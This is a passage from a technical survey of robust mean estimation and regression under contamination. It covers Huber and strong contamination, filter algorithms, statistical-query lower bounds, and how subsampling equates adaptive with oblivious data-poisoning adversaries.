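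The number of unshifted observations exceeds the number of shifted ones by n − 2k. A consistent estimator exists exactly when this surplus grows faster than √n. For example, if the surplus is 2% of the sample, the error still tends to zero, whereas under Huber contamination it would stay large.

Kotekal and Gao's estimator tests each candidate μ at all frequencies ω up to a limit of order √log n. At each frequency, it divides the data's empirical characteristic function by φ and measures how closely the result can be matched by (1 − ε)e^{iωμ} plus any complex number of modulus at most ε. It returns the candidate whose worst mismatch is smallest. A grid search over candidates and frequencies is enough because all the outliers together contribute a single complex number at each frequency, whereas methods that fit each shift separately have up to n unknowns. Versions of the estimator also work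 when k and σ are unknown.

Earlier Fourier estimators by Cai and Jin relied on the outliers' contribution vanishing at high frequencies. This holds if the shifts are smoothly spread out, but if an adversary gives every outlier the same shift, their contribution has the same magnitude at every frequency.

The limit of one half does not apply if all shifts point in the same direction. Kotekal and Gao report that an estimator can then be consistent even when 90% of the observations are shifted upward, because the lowest observations are mostly clean. The error shrinks only as a power of 1/log n.

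### Many dimensions

One can estimate a d-dimensional mean by projecting the data onto many directions and estimating the one-dimensional mean along each. For Gaussian noise with identity covariance and constant ε, this takes about d·2^O(1/r²) observations, which is close to optimal. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d, and so does the running time. The estimator of Kalavasis and colleagues uses only polynomially many directions, but for Gaussian noise it needs a number of observations exponential in d.

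The algorithm in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. For ε up to 0.49, it needs d/r² + 2^O(1/r²) observations, up to small factors, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the data. It does not require ε as an input.

The algorithm first finds a rough centre with a method for Huber contamination and subtracts it, so that the remaining mean μ has constant length. It then looks for a small subspace that contains nearly all of μ. For an observation x from a Gaussian with mean m and identity covariance, the average of xxᵀ − I is mmᵀ, so the clean observations contribute (1 − ε)μμᵀ to the average over the whole dataset. The outliers can only add to this matrix in every direction, so they cannot cancel the clean part. The algorithm can therefore discard any direction in which the matrix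 is small, because little of μ lies in it.

Distant outliers could make the matrix large in many directions and leave few directions to discard, so the algorithm multiplies the contribution of each observation x by a weight proportional to e^(−γ‖x‖²). An outlier with mean m then contributes about mmᵀ·e^(−γ‖m‖²), whose size is at most of order 1/γ however far away m is, so at most about 1/(γr²) directions can remain. Choosing γ close to 1/√d reduces the dimension from d to about √d/r².

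For d = 1,000,000 and r = 0.5, ignoring constants, the first round leaves 4,000 dimensions and the second about 250. A smaller γ would cut the dimension less, and a larger one would give huge weights to the rare observations with small ‖x‖, so the average would need far more data. Once the dimension is near 1/r⁴, the algorithm uses a larger γ despite the extra data required, to reduce the dimension to about 1/r². The exhaustive search over directions then takes 2^O(1/r²) time, which is no more than the number of observations any method needs.

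### A common mean and unequal variances

An adversary might instead change the variances but not the means. Suppose the observations are independent Gaussians with the same mean μ but different, unknown standard deviations, as when instruments of unknown quality measure the same quantity. *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model* (2020) assumes that m of the n standard deviations are at most 1 and the others can have any size.

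If the learner knew the standard deviations, a weighted average would have an error of at most 1/√m, and a single precise observation would be enough for an error of about 1. When the standard deviations are unknown, the results for symmetric noise apply with α = m/n. The median's error is then of order √n/m if m is well above √n. With fewer precise observations, its error can be arbitrarily large.

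Fewer precise observations are needed when the noise is Gaussian, because Gaussian noise has more structure than symmetry alone. Suppose 20 of 10,000 observations are precise and the others have standard deviation R. If R = 10,000, an interval of length 4 around μ contains about 19 precise observations, while other intervals of that length contain fewer than two observations on average. μ can be located from this cluster, even though the median would typically be off by about 100. If R = 25, the interval around μ also contains about 640 imprecise observations, and random fluctuations of about 25 in that count hide the cluster. However, the average of all the data is then typically off by only about 0.25.

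In general, the average is off by about R/√n, and the cluster stands out if m is well above √(n/R). If the cluster is hidden, R is at most about n/m², so the average is off by at most about √n/m². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this error is small once m exceeds n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000.

The variances can differ more than they do in this calculation. *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (Compton and Valiant, 2024) proves that n^(1/4) precise observations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the error to tend to zero whatever the other variances are. Earlier methods needed about √n.

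Chierichetti and co-authors studied the problem in 2014, mainly for cases where only about log n observations are precise. Their estimator looks for samples that lie unusually close together. They also proved that when the variances are unknown, even the best estimator can do worse than maximum likelihood with known variances.

*Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (2019) extends this line of work beyond Gaussians to any symmetric, unimodal noise, so that each sample's density has a single peak at μ. Unimodality ensures that an interval centred at μ is expected to contain at least as many samples as any other interval of the same length. If the errors were ±5, the samples would cluster at μ − 5 and μ + 5 instead of at μ.

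In d dimensions, an observation is precise if its variance is at most 1 in every direction. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose error, up to logarithmic factors, is the one-dimensional error plus √(d/m), where m is the number of precise observations. The second term is the error the learner would get by averaging the precise observations if it knew which they were. So m must exceed both n^(1/4) and d. With a million observations in 200 dimensions, these thresholds are about 32 and 200, so d is the larger requirement.

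## Gaussian means under Huber and strong contamination

Under Huber and strong contamination, the adversary can put an outlier anywhere, unlike under mean-shift contamination, where noise is added to each outlier. No estimator is consistent at constant ε under either Huber or strong contamination, but the two models differ in how much error remains. Here the clean observations are Gaussian with unknown mean μ and identity covariance (so σ = 1), and n is large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

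### The median in one dimension

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and suppose the adversary places all outliers far above μ. Under Huber contamination, the share of observations below m is (1 − ε)Φ(m − μ). This share is one half at the median, so the median's error is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Under strong contamination, the adversary moves the lowest εn points to the top. The share of points below the median m is then Φ(m − μ) − ε, and setting this equal to 1/2 gives an error of m − μ = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

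| ε | Median's error, Huber | Median's error, strong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.253 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.319 | 0.524 | 1.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.967 | 1.282 | 1.32 |

For small ε, the median's error is about 1.25ε under Huber contamination and 2.5ε under strong contamination. Adding a point above the median moves it up by half a rank, and deleting a point below it moves it up by another half, so an adversary who can do both can move the median twice as far.

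No estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are δ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. As in regression, the adversary can make them indistinguishable when this distance is ε/(1 − ε) under Huber contamination, or 2ε if it can also delete samples. Any estimator must then have an error of at least δ/2 on one of them, and solving for δ/2 gives exactly the two formulas for the median's error.

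A total variation shift fixed in advance is enough to cause the larger error, as in the earlier example with 100 observations. Conversely, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) prove in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that the median keeps the smaller error, up to lower-order terms, when the adversary sees the clean points but can only add to them. They call this adversary "strong contamination", a name that most authors reserve for one who can also delete clean points.

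### The halfspace median

The coordinate-wise median is inaccurate in high dimension. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, outliers that are very large in every coordinate move each coordinate's median by 0.14, so the estimate is off by 14 in Euclidean distance.

John Tukey's halfspace median avoids this growth. The depth of a point θ is the smallest share of the data in any closed halfspace whose boundary passes through θ. The halfspace median is the point of greatest depth.

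Under Huber contamination, every halfspace through μ contains at least about (1 − ε)/2 of the data, so the deepest point has at least that depth. Consider a point θ at distance r from μ. The halfspace that starts at θ and faces away from μ contains a share (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(r)) of clean points, plus at most ε of outliers. If θ is the deepest point, this must be at least (1 − ε)/2, which gives

Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε).

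For ε = 0.1, r is at most 0.28 in any dimension. The same calculation for strong contamination gives Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + 2ε, so r ≤ 0.52 at ε = 0.1. Both errors are of order ε, and a sample of order d/ε² is enough to achieve them. Clean data requires a sample of the same order for an error of that size.

Like regression depth, halfspace depth takes too long to maximise in high dimension. Even checking a candidate mean requires finding a direction in which it is far from the median of the projected data. A few outliers may reveal that direction, but trying random directions rarely finds it, because a random projection of the data looks almost perfectly Gaussian.

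### The filter

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) reports that, until shortly before, every known polynomial-time estimator had an error of order ε√d. The filter, from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), removed the dependence on d. It searches for suspicious directions by computing variances, which is fast:

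1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the data.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance. If this variance is at most 1 plus a constant times ε·log(1/ε), return the mean.
3. Otherwise project the data onto v and delete points in the tails, where there are more than a Gaussian would produce.
4. Repeat with the remaining data.

For example, let d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the outliers are centred at distance 50 from μ along a direction v, with a little less spread than the clean points in the other directions. Each outlier is then about 100 from μ, as is each clean point, so distance from μ does not distinguish them. The outliers move the mean by 5, but they also raise the variance along v from 1 to about 226. After projection onto v, the clean points lie within about 5 of μ and the outliers lie near 50, so one round removes them.

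The filter can return the mean when all variances are small because outliers cannot move the mean far without adding variance. If they are on average Δ away from μ along v, they move the mean by εΔ, and the variance along v is at least 1 − ε + ε(1 − ε)Δ². If the variance is at most 1 + λ, the mean has therefore moved by at most

√(ε(ε + λ)/(1 − ε)).

The filter's threshold λ is of order ε·log(1/ε), which gives an error bound of order ε√log(1/ε). To reach order ε, the filter would need λ to be of order ε.

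An algorithm cannot detect every harmful outlier by looking at one direction at a time. For ε = 0.01, 1% of the clean points lie more than 2.33 standard deviations out in any given direction. If the adversary places all its outliers at 2.33, the mean moves by 0.023 and the variance rises only to 1.044. Deleting every point from there outwards would remove as many clean points as outliers, and losing those clean points would shift the mean by 0.027 in the opposite direction. In general, a point only becomes suspicious at a distance of about √(2 ln(1/ε)), which explains the logarithm in the error.

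A later paper, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), shows that the filter needs close to the minimum possible number of observations and also works under much weaker assumptions on the clean data.

### Many directions at once

If the adversary can only add points, an algorithm can remove the logarithm by examining several directions together. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the outliers raise the variance to 1.02 in each of 20 perpendicular directions. The outliers' projections onto these directions must then have an average squared length of 60. The average for clean points is 20, and only about seven in a million exceed 60, so the algorithm can delete the points above 60 and lose almost no clean ones. With a single direction, the threshold would be 3, which 8% of clean points exceed.

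In their 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues apply this filter until only about log(1/ε) directions still have a variance noticeably above 1 + O(ε). In all the others, the mean of the remaining data is accurate to order ε. In the space spanned by the high-variance directions, the algorithm computes the median along a dense grid of directions. Each median confines μ to a narrow slab, and the algorithm returns the centre of a small ball that contains the intersection of the slabs. This takes time exponential in the number of high-variance directions, but since there are only about log(1/ε) of them, the time is polynomial in 1/ε.

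The final error is about 1.77ε, which is √2 times the one-dimensional lower bound of 1.25ε. The algorithm must discard at most an O(ε/log(1/ε)) fraction of the clean points, because discarding an ε fraction would do the same damage as an adversary who can delete clean points.

The theorem needs a sample of order d⁶/ε². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to d/ε², with both bounds holding up to logarithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the reduction is from 10¹⁴ observations to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2023 algorithm's running time is almost proportional to the size of the dataset when ε is not extremely small.

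The algorithm is fast because it chooses directions at random, favoring those with high variance. If an algorithm picks its directions deterministically, the adversary can place many outliers in other directions, where they survive each round. Random choices can also fail if a few directions dominate the covariance and the algorithm keeps drawing nearly the same one. In that case, the algorithm sets one dominant direction aside and continues with the rest.

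### How deletions hide additions

An adversary who can delete points as well as add them can defeat the variance check. Suppose again that ε = 0.01. Deleting the top 1% of a standard Gaussian lowers the mean by 0.027, close to the approximation ε√(2 ln(1/ε)) = 0.030. It also lowers the variance to 0.94, which lets the adversary add outliers on the other side without raising the variance above 1. If the adversary replaces the deleted points with points at −2.74, the variance returns to 1 and the mean is 0.054 too low.

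If the variance must stay at 1, an adversary who can both add and delete points can move the mean further than one limited to either operation. Adding alone or deleting alone can move it by at most ε/√(1 − ε).

| Allowed changes, ε = 0.01 | Largest shift of the mean with variance 1 |
|---|---|
| Add 1% | 0.010 |
| Delete 1% | 0.010 |
| Delete 1% and add 1% | 0.054 |

The median of the same data is off by only 0.025. In one dimension the median is enough, but in high dimension the learner does not know in which direction to take it. If the adversary makes the change only along a hidden direction v, the covariance matrix is still the identity. The mean and covariance of the data then match those of a clean Gaussian whose mean is 0.054 from the true one, so the learner cannot use them to find v.

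The third moments still differ from a Gaussian's, because the corrupted distribution has a skewness of −0.24 along v instead of 0. With d = 1,000, however, there are about 170 million different products of three coordinates to average, and an adversary who accepts a somewhat smaller shift can make the third moments match too.

### The lower bound for efficient algorithms

The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues extends this construction to any number m of moments. Let φ be the standard Gaussian density. Suppose the true mean along v is δ, so that the clean density there is φ(x − δ). The corrupted density is

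- φ(x − δ) + p(x) for |x| ≤ C, with C about √ln(1/δ);
- φ(x − δ) for |x| > C.

Here p is the polynomial of degree m that makes the total probability 1 and the first m moments equal to those of a Gaussian with mean zero. The adversary deletes probability mass where p is negative and adds it where p is positive.

The adversary can move probability over a distance of order C, so it needs to move only about δ/C of the probability to cancel a mean of δ. Matching more moments requires moving more probability, and the paper bounds the total at order δm²/√log(1/δ). An adversary with budget ε can therefore hide a mean of order ε√log(1/ε)/m².

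Two such distributions with hidden directions v and v′ have a correlation of order |v·v′|^(m+1) relative to the standard Gaussian. Random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have |v·v′| near 0.01, so for m = 2 the correlation is about 10⁻⁶. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and each statistical query can rule out only a few of them unless its answer is extremely precise.

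The resulting theorem shows that, to reach error of order ε√log(1/ε)/m², an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or an answer so precise that simulating it takes about d^(m/3) observations. Reaching order ε requires m to grow like log^(1/4)(1/ε), so no polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches order ε with d^O(√log(1/ε)) observations and a similar running time, by also filtering on higher moments. The exponents of the lower bound and the algorithm differ, but both grow as ε shrinks.

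The noise in these instances is smooth, so lattice methods offer no obvious way around the bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in 2023 that the evidence extends to low-degree polynomials.

The gap is numerically modest, since the factor √ln(1/ε) is 1.5 at ε = 0.1, 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.7 at ε = 10⁻⁶. By comparison, the filter improves on the coordinate medians by a factor of order √d, up to the same logarithm. The required m is also tiny at such values of ε, so the theorem describes how the problem behaves as ε tends to zero and is of little use for a particular dataset with 1% corruption.

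### Deletion, not sight

The gap between Huber and strong contamination does not depend on the strong adversary's ability to see the sample, which a Huber adversary lacks. The hard distribution in the lower bound is fixed before any data are drawn, and the observations are independent draws from it. Its total variation distance from the clean Gaussian is at most ε.

The 2017 algorithm achieves error of order ε even when the adversary sees all the clean points before adding outliers. Its analysis requires only that the clean sample resemble a Gaussian in certain respects, such as the share of points in every halfspace and the average of every quadratic polynomial. A large sample does so with high probability, and the guarantee then holds for any set of added points, including those chosen to exploit the sample.

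| | Adversary can only add | Adversary can add and delete |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts before the sampling** | Huber contamination: ε | Total variation shift: ε√log(1/ε) |
| **Sees the sample first** | Adaptive adding: ε | Strong contamination: ε√log(1/ε) |

The entries give the order of the smallest error that known polynomial-time algorithms achieve. With unlimited computation, all four would be ε. The two rows are identical, and the logarithm appears in only one column.

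Blanc and Valiant's equivalence explains why the rows agree, since their conversion keeps an efficient algorithm efficient. An adversary that sees the sample can still raise the amount of data needed by a polynomial factor, as in Canonne and colleagues' problem of testing whether a mean is zero when running time is unlimited.

### What the efficient algorithms rely on

Restricting the adversary to adding points helps the learner only if the learner knows that the clean data are Gaussian, or at least symmetric and smooth near the centre. If the learner knows only that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, a cluster with 1% of the data at 2.33 could be the adversary's work or part of the clean distribution, and the two explanations imply means that differ by about 0.023. For this wider class, the 2017 paper proves that an error of order ε√log(1/ε) is unavoidable even in one dimension,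 regardless of running time.

The algorithms also rely on knowing the covariance, because they compare the variance in each direction with 1. For Gaussians with unknown covariance, the 2017 paper's algorithm still achieves error of order ε in total variation distance against added points, but its running time contains a factor of (1/ε)^O(log⁴(1/ε)), which grows faster than any power of 1/ε. If the adversary can also delete points, the SQ bound for estimating the covariance is of order ε·log(1/ε).

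Knowing the covariance matters in regression too. In their 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that regression under Huber contamination has no gap between what is possible and what is possible efficiently when the covariates have identity covariance, but has one when the covariance is unknown. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues had given the first polynomial-time algorithm with error of order σε for Gaussian regression under Huber contamination, where earlier ones had an extra factor of √log(1/ε). The 2023 algorithm selects observations by their responses so that the covariates of the selected clean observations are nearly Gaussian with mean proportional to β*, which reduces estimating β* to robust mean estimation.

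Sparsity creates a different gap, which does not come from deletion. When only k of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, about k·log d observations are enough to estimate μ to constant accuracy, with or without a small share of outliers. The 2016 paper proves that efficient SQ algorithms need close to k² observations, even under Huber contamination. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches an error of order ε with k²/ε² observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million observations. Outliers added in advance therefore raise the amount of data that fast algorithms need to estimate a sparse mean, but not the order of the error they can reach.

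## What seeing the sample is worth, and subsampling as a remedy

In Gaussian mean estimation, an adversary who sees the sample causes an error of the same order as one who does not. In other tasks, seeing the sample makes the adversary much stronger, and the learner needs far more data to compensate.

### Testing a mean

Canonne and colleagues found a natural example by studying a yes-or-no question instead of estimation. The learner receives n points from a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and must decide whether its mean is zero or at least δ away from zero.

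On clean data, the learner can test whether the mean is zero by adding up the points and measuring the length of the sum. If the mean is zero, the squared length is about nd, with a standard deviation of n√(2d). A mean of length δ adds n²δ², which the learner can detect once n is well above √d/δ². For d = 10⁸ and δ = 0.1, that is a million points, up to constants. Estimating the mean to within δ takes about d/δ² points, or ten billion.

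Now let an adversary corrupt a fraction ε of the points, with ε smaller than δ by at least a logarithmic factor. If the adversary fixes its values before the sampling, the best possible test needs

max( √d/δ², dε³/δ⁴, min( d^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/δ^(8/3), dε/δ² ) )

points, up to logarithmic factors. If the adversary sees the clean points first, the best possible test needs

max( √d/δ², dε²/δ⁴ ).

For ε = 0.01 in the same example, these formulas give 4.6 million points against the oblivious adversary and 100 million against the adaptive one.

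A rough calculation explains the larger number. Let S be the sum of the clean points, which has length about √(nd). An adversary who sees the sample can draw outliers that look like clean points and then shift each one by one unit in the direction opposite to S. This changes an outlier's inner product with S by √(nd), no more than the usual variation among clean points, so no outlier looks suspicious. But all εn shifts point the same way, so together they lower the squared length of the total by about 2εn√(nd). This cancels the n²δ² term that reveals a nonzero mean, as long as n is below the order of dε²/δ⁴.

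An adversary that has not seen the sample doesn't know the direction of S, so it can only align its outliers with one another. A learner with unlimited time can search for groups of points that are too well aligned.

Such a search is too slow for large datasets, and the gap seems to vanish for fast algorithms. Canonne and colleagues give a test that runs in quadratic time and needs only about max(√d/δ², dε²/δ⁴) points, even against the adaptive adversary. The result holds if δ is at least of order ε√log(1/ε). They also prove that low-degree polynomials need that many points even under Huber contamination. In the example, a learner restricted to known fast methods needs about 100 million points whether or not the adversary sees the data.

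The lower bound against the adaptive adversary still holds if it can only add points, so the gap does not come from deletion.

### Tasks where sight matters more

Blanc and Valiant give a simpler example, in which the adversary deletes half the data. The clean distribution is uniform on an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to N, and the learner's task is to estimate the subset's size.

Suppose N is a million, and the learner has to tell a subset of 100,000 numbers from the full million. It can do this by counting matching pairs among its draws. With 3,000 draws, the expected count is 4.5 for the full million and 45 for the subset. An adversary who deletes half of the distribution in advance can at most double the probability of any number. This can raise the expected count for the full million to at most 9 and cannot lower either count, so the two cases remain easy to tell apart.

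An adversary who sees the draws can delete the repeats. Out of 100,000 draws, about 95,000 are distinct if the subset is the full million, and about 63,000 if it has 100,000 members. In both cases the adversary can hand over 50,000 distinct numbers. If the smaller subset is random, the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. In general, about √N draws are enough against the oblivious adversary, but the learner needs about N against the adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

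*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions that a learner can identify when an oblivious adversary adds points, but that no amount of data lets it identify when an adaptive adversary does. Each distribution has a hidden finite set. Most draws are blanks, which carry no information. About one draw in 10, say, is a random member of the hidden set, and one in 1,000 is a label that identifies the set. On clean data, the learner only has to wait for a label.

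Suppose the hidden set has a trillion members. An adversary who sees the sample can find a much smaller set that contains every member drawn, and add labels for that set as often as the true labels appear. The data are then equally consistent with the large set being real and the small set's labels forged, or the reverse. The two possible distributions are about 0.1 apart in total variation distance, so any learner has an error of at least 0.05 about half the time under one of them, although the adversary added only about 0.1% of the data.

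An oblivious adversary has to choose the small set before the draws, so almost none of the members drawn will belong to it. The learner can therefore dismiss the forged label.

The class also contains distributions whose labels are much rarer relative to the members, so the error can exceed any fixed multiple of the adversary's share. Lechner and colleagues themselves call the problem somewhat contrived.

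### Choosing which feature to attack

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) studies a regression problem in which an adversary who sees the sample can use it to choose a target. The learner uses the Lasso, least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, to find which features affect the response. The adversary adds k rows of bounded size and wins if the set of selected features changes.

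The Lasso selects a feature when the sum of its products with the residuals exceeds a threshold λ in absolute value. A poison row with a 1 in the chosen feature, zeros elsewhere and a response of 1 adds 1 to that sum. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues used 300 observations of 500,000 Gaussian features, with λ at about 125. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the sum for an irrelevant feature has mean zero and standard deviation √300, or about 17, so an adversary who picks a feature blindly needs about 125 rows. But the largest of 500,000 such sums is about 82 in absolute value by chance, and an adversary who can find that feature needs only about 43 rows.

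Deng and colleagues prove that adding features can make the gap arbitrarily wide. For any k, there is a problem of this kind in which the oblivious adversary succeeds at most 1% of the time and the adaptive one at least 99% of the time. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm and the distribution of the data, but it can't tell which irrelevant feature is vulnerable because each is equally likely to be.

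They also varied how much of the data the attacker could see. On two gene-expression datasets, with 171 and 187 patients and thousands of genes, an attacker who saw half the patients still could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On images of handwritten digits, where the data are less noisy, the number of poison rows needed fell faster as the attacker saw more.

### Collecting more data and using less

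In these examples the adversary fits its corruption to the exact sample the algorithm will use. The learner can prevent this by collecting m > n points, letting the adversary corrupt them, and then running the algorithm on n of them chosen at random.

The contrived algorithm described earlier answers yes if the number of heads among 100,000 tosses is a multiple of 100. An adaptive adversary can always force a yes by altering at most 50 tosses. If the learner instead collects 200,000 tosses and counts heads in a random half, the count varies from one random half to another with a standard deviation of about 110, whatever the adversary did. Its last two digits are therefore practically uniform, and the answer is yes about 1% of the time, as it is against an oblivious adversary. The adversary can still control only the overall share of heads, which an oblivious adversary can control too.

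Blanc and Valiant prove that this works for every algorithm and for every pair of adversaries in their framework, which sets a price for each change to a data point. Let D be the largest number of different values into which the adversary may turn any one point, and let τ be the desired accuracy. If

m = O( n⁴·(ln D)²/τ⁴ ),

then running the algorithm on a random n of m adaptively corrupted points is equivalent, up to τ, to running it on n obliviously corrupted ones. More precisely, for any set of outputs, the highest probability that the adversary can give to that set differs by at most τ between the two settings. Since the original algorithm does not change, a fast algorithm stays fast.

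The adversary can still make the selected points depend on one another. Suppose the clean data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of the pool. It can turn every toss into whichever side is more common, so any two selected tosses are both heads or both tails, with equal probability. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce this result, but an oblivious adversary can, by flipping one coin in advance and making every toss match it.

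Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is within τ of an oblivious one that picks its corruption at random in advance. Randomising doesn't help an oblivious adversary, because at least one of the corruptions it could pick does at least as much harm as the average.

The exponent 4 comes from balancing two errors. The proof reveals k random points of the corrupted pool, which makes the remaining points less dependent on one another. For n selected points to be nearly independent, k must be of order n²·ln D/τ². But the revealed points also give information about the pool, and the pool's distribution given that information may no longer be a corruption that an oblivious adversary is allowed to make. This second error is of order n√(k·ln D/m). Keeping it below τ requires m of order n²k·ln D/τ², which is n⁴(ln D)²/τ⁴.

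### How practical the theorem is

The table gives the pool size for τ = 0.1, ignoring the constant. D is 2 if the adversary can only delete points, because each point is either kept or deleted, and it is also 2 if the adversary can only flip yes-or-no labels. If the adversary can replace a point made of 100 32-bit numbers, D is 2³²⁰⁰.

| Points used by the algorithm | Pool, D = 2 | Pool, D = 2³²⁰⁰ |
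|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²² |

With a pool of a billion points, the theorem guarantees the behaviour of an algorithm that uses about 20 of them. This is impractical as a recipe, because nobody would throw away that much data for the guarantee. The theorem's main value is in ruling out an exponential gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries in any ordinary statistical task.

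A smaller pool may be enough. Subset counting shows that some tasks need a pool of order n², up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knows where between n² and n⁴ the worst case lies. Some dependence on D is also unavoidable, because Blanc and Valiant prove that subsampling can fail for some algorithms if m is below n·ln D, up to factors of ln n.

The dependence on D also explains why the theorem does not contradict the result of Lechner and colleagues. Their adversary can add a label for any subset of the hidden set, and a set with M members has 2^M subsets, so ln D is at least about 0.69M. The theorem therefore requires more draws than the hidden set has members, and a sample that large would reveal the set without any labels. Since the class contains hidden sets of every finite size, no single m is enough.

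Some algorithms need a much smaller pool than the theorem requires, as the coin-toss example shows, and statistical query algorithms, a large class, need no subsampling. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022 that these algorithms behave almost the same against both kinds of adversary if the learner rounds each average to a multiple of the tolerance. With k queries and tolerance τ, a sample of order k·log(1/τ)/τ² is enough, the same order as on clean data.

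Suppose the adversary wants to push the answer to a single query, the average of some bounded function, as high as possible. Changing one clean point changes the highest average it can reach by at most about 1/n, so this maximum varies little between samples, and its expected value is no higher than what an oblivious adversary can reach. Rounding the answers extends the argument to many queries, because it leaves only finitely many possible sequences of answers. Many robust estimators, including the filter for Gaussian means, need only averages of this kind, which helps explain why seeing the sample helps the adversary so little in estimation.

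The same paper proved the subsampling theorem for adversaries that only add points, with a pool of order n⁴·log|X|/τ², where |X| is the number of possible data points. The theorem covers the adversary of Deng and colleagues, so the Lasso would resist it after subsampling from a large enough pool. The paper also showed that, for a fixed accuracy, if any algorithm matches the oblivious performance with a pool of m points, subsampling does so with about m².

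### Rare failures, and adding against replacing

The factor 1/τ⁴ makes the theorem poorly suited to guaranteeing a small failure probability τ. At τ = 0.001, that factor alone is 10¹².

The usual way to make failure less likely is to train several times on separate data and keep the result that does best on held-out examples. This can go wrong under nasty noise because the adversary sees all the data and can corrupt the held-out examples to favour a bad result. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives a more careful procedure whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

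The paper uses this procedure and the subsampling theorem to compare nasty noise with malicious noise, whose adversary corrupts only examples chosen by chance. The task is to learn a rule that labels examples yes or no. The two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent for fast algorithms that must work for every distribution of the examples. A fast algorithm with error r under malicious noise at rate ε can be converted into one with error about (1 − ε)r + ε under nasty noise at the same rate. For ε = 0.1, the best deterministic rules have 11% error under malicious noise, and the conversion gives 20%, which is also the best that deterministic rules can do under nasty noise.

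The conversion works because subsampling reduces nasty noise to a total variation shift, which leaves a share 1 − ε of the data correctly labelled. The distribution of these examples may differ from the original one, but an algorithm that works for every distribution still has error r on them. At worst, it is wrong on all of the missing part, which has probability ε.

This argument fails if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, the paper constructs rules that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate, while no fast algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The same result holds with any constant factor in place of a hundred.

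This does not conflict with the subsampling theorem, because the two kinds of noise belong to different pairs, and only nasty noise lets the adversary remove clean data of its choice.

For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, the gap is at most a factor of two. Such an algorithm gives the same output if someone adds x twice, once labelled yes and once labelled no. An adversary who can only add examples can therefore replace a clean example by adding two, one with the same x and the opposite label to cancel it, and one that is the new example. Algorithms that only use averages of the label times some function of x have this property, since the contradictory pair contributes zero.

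### Why subsampling does not rescue regression

Regression tolerates corruption of nearly all responses when the errors are independent of the covariates, but an adaptive adversary can defeat every estimator by corrupting half the responses. Subsampling does not close this gap, despite the equivalence between adaptive and oblivious adversaries, because the oblivious adversary in the theorem can still make its errors depend on the covariates.

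In the earlier dataset with 5,000 points on each of two lines, a random subsample of 1,000 observations contains about 500 from each line. Subsampling selects whole observations, so each response keeps the error that the adversary chose based on its covariates.

The consistent estimators for a small constant ε do not carry over either, because the oblivious counterpart of an adversary that corrupts any εn responses can still concentrate its corruption on some values of x.

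### Secret data or secret selection

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping the training data secret could partly defend against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data do not give much more robustness than public data. The two papers measure the benefit differently. Canonne and colleagues ask how many points the best test needs, so a factor of 20 counts as a large saving. Blanc and Valiant ignore any polynomial increase in sample size, even from n to n⁴.

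Secrecy therefore matters most to a learner who can't collect more data. The smaller gene-expression dataset of Deng and colleagues has 171 patients, too few for the subsampling theorem to guarantee anything. If an attacker needs to see the data to find the vulnerable gene, hiding the data is a more useful defence than subsampling. Deng and colleagues compare the hidden sample to the secret randomness used in cryptography, because the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution but not the particular sample. They suggest that the benefit of secrecy is a reason to train with protocols that let several parties compute a model together without seeing one another's data.

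Differential privacy limits the influence of any single data point on the output, so it can also limit poisoning. Its guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the whole training set.

Hiding the sample does not affect the errors that an adversary can cause by knowing only the distribution, such as the error floor of order σε in mean estimation and regression. In mean testing, hiding the sample saves a factor of about 20, but only for a learner with unlimited computing time.

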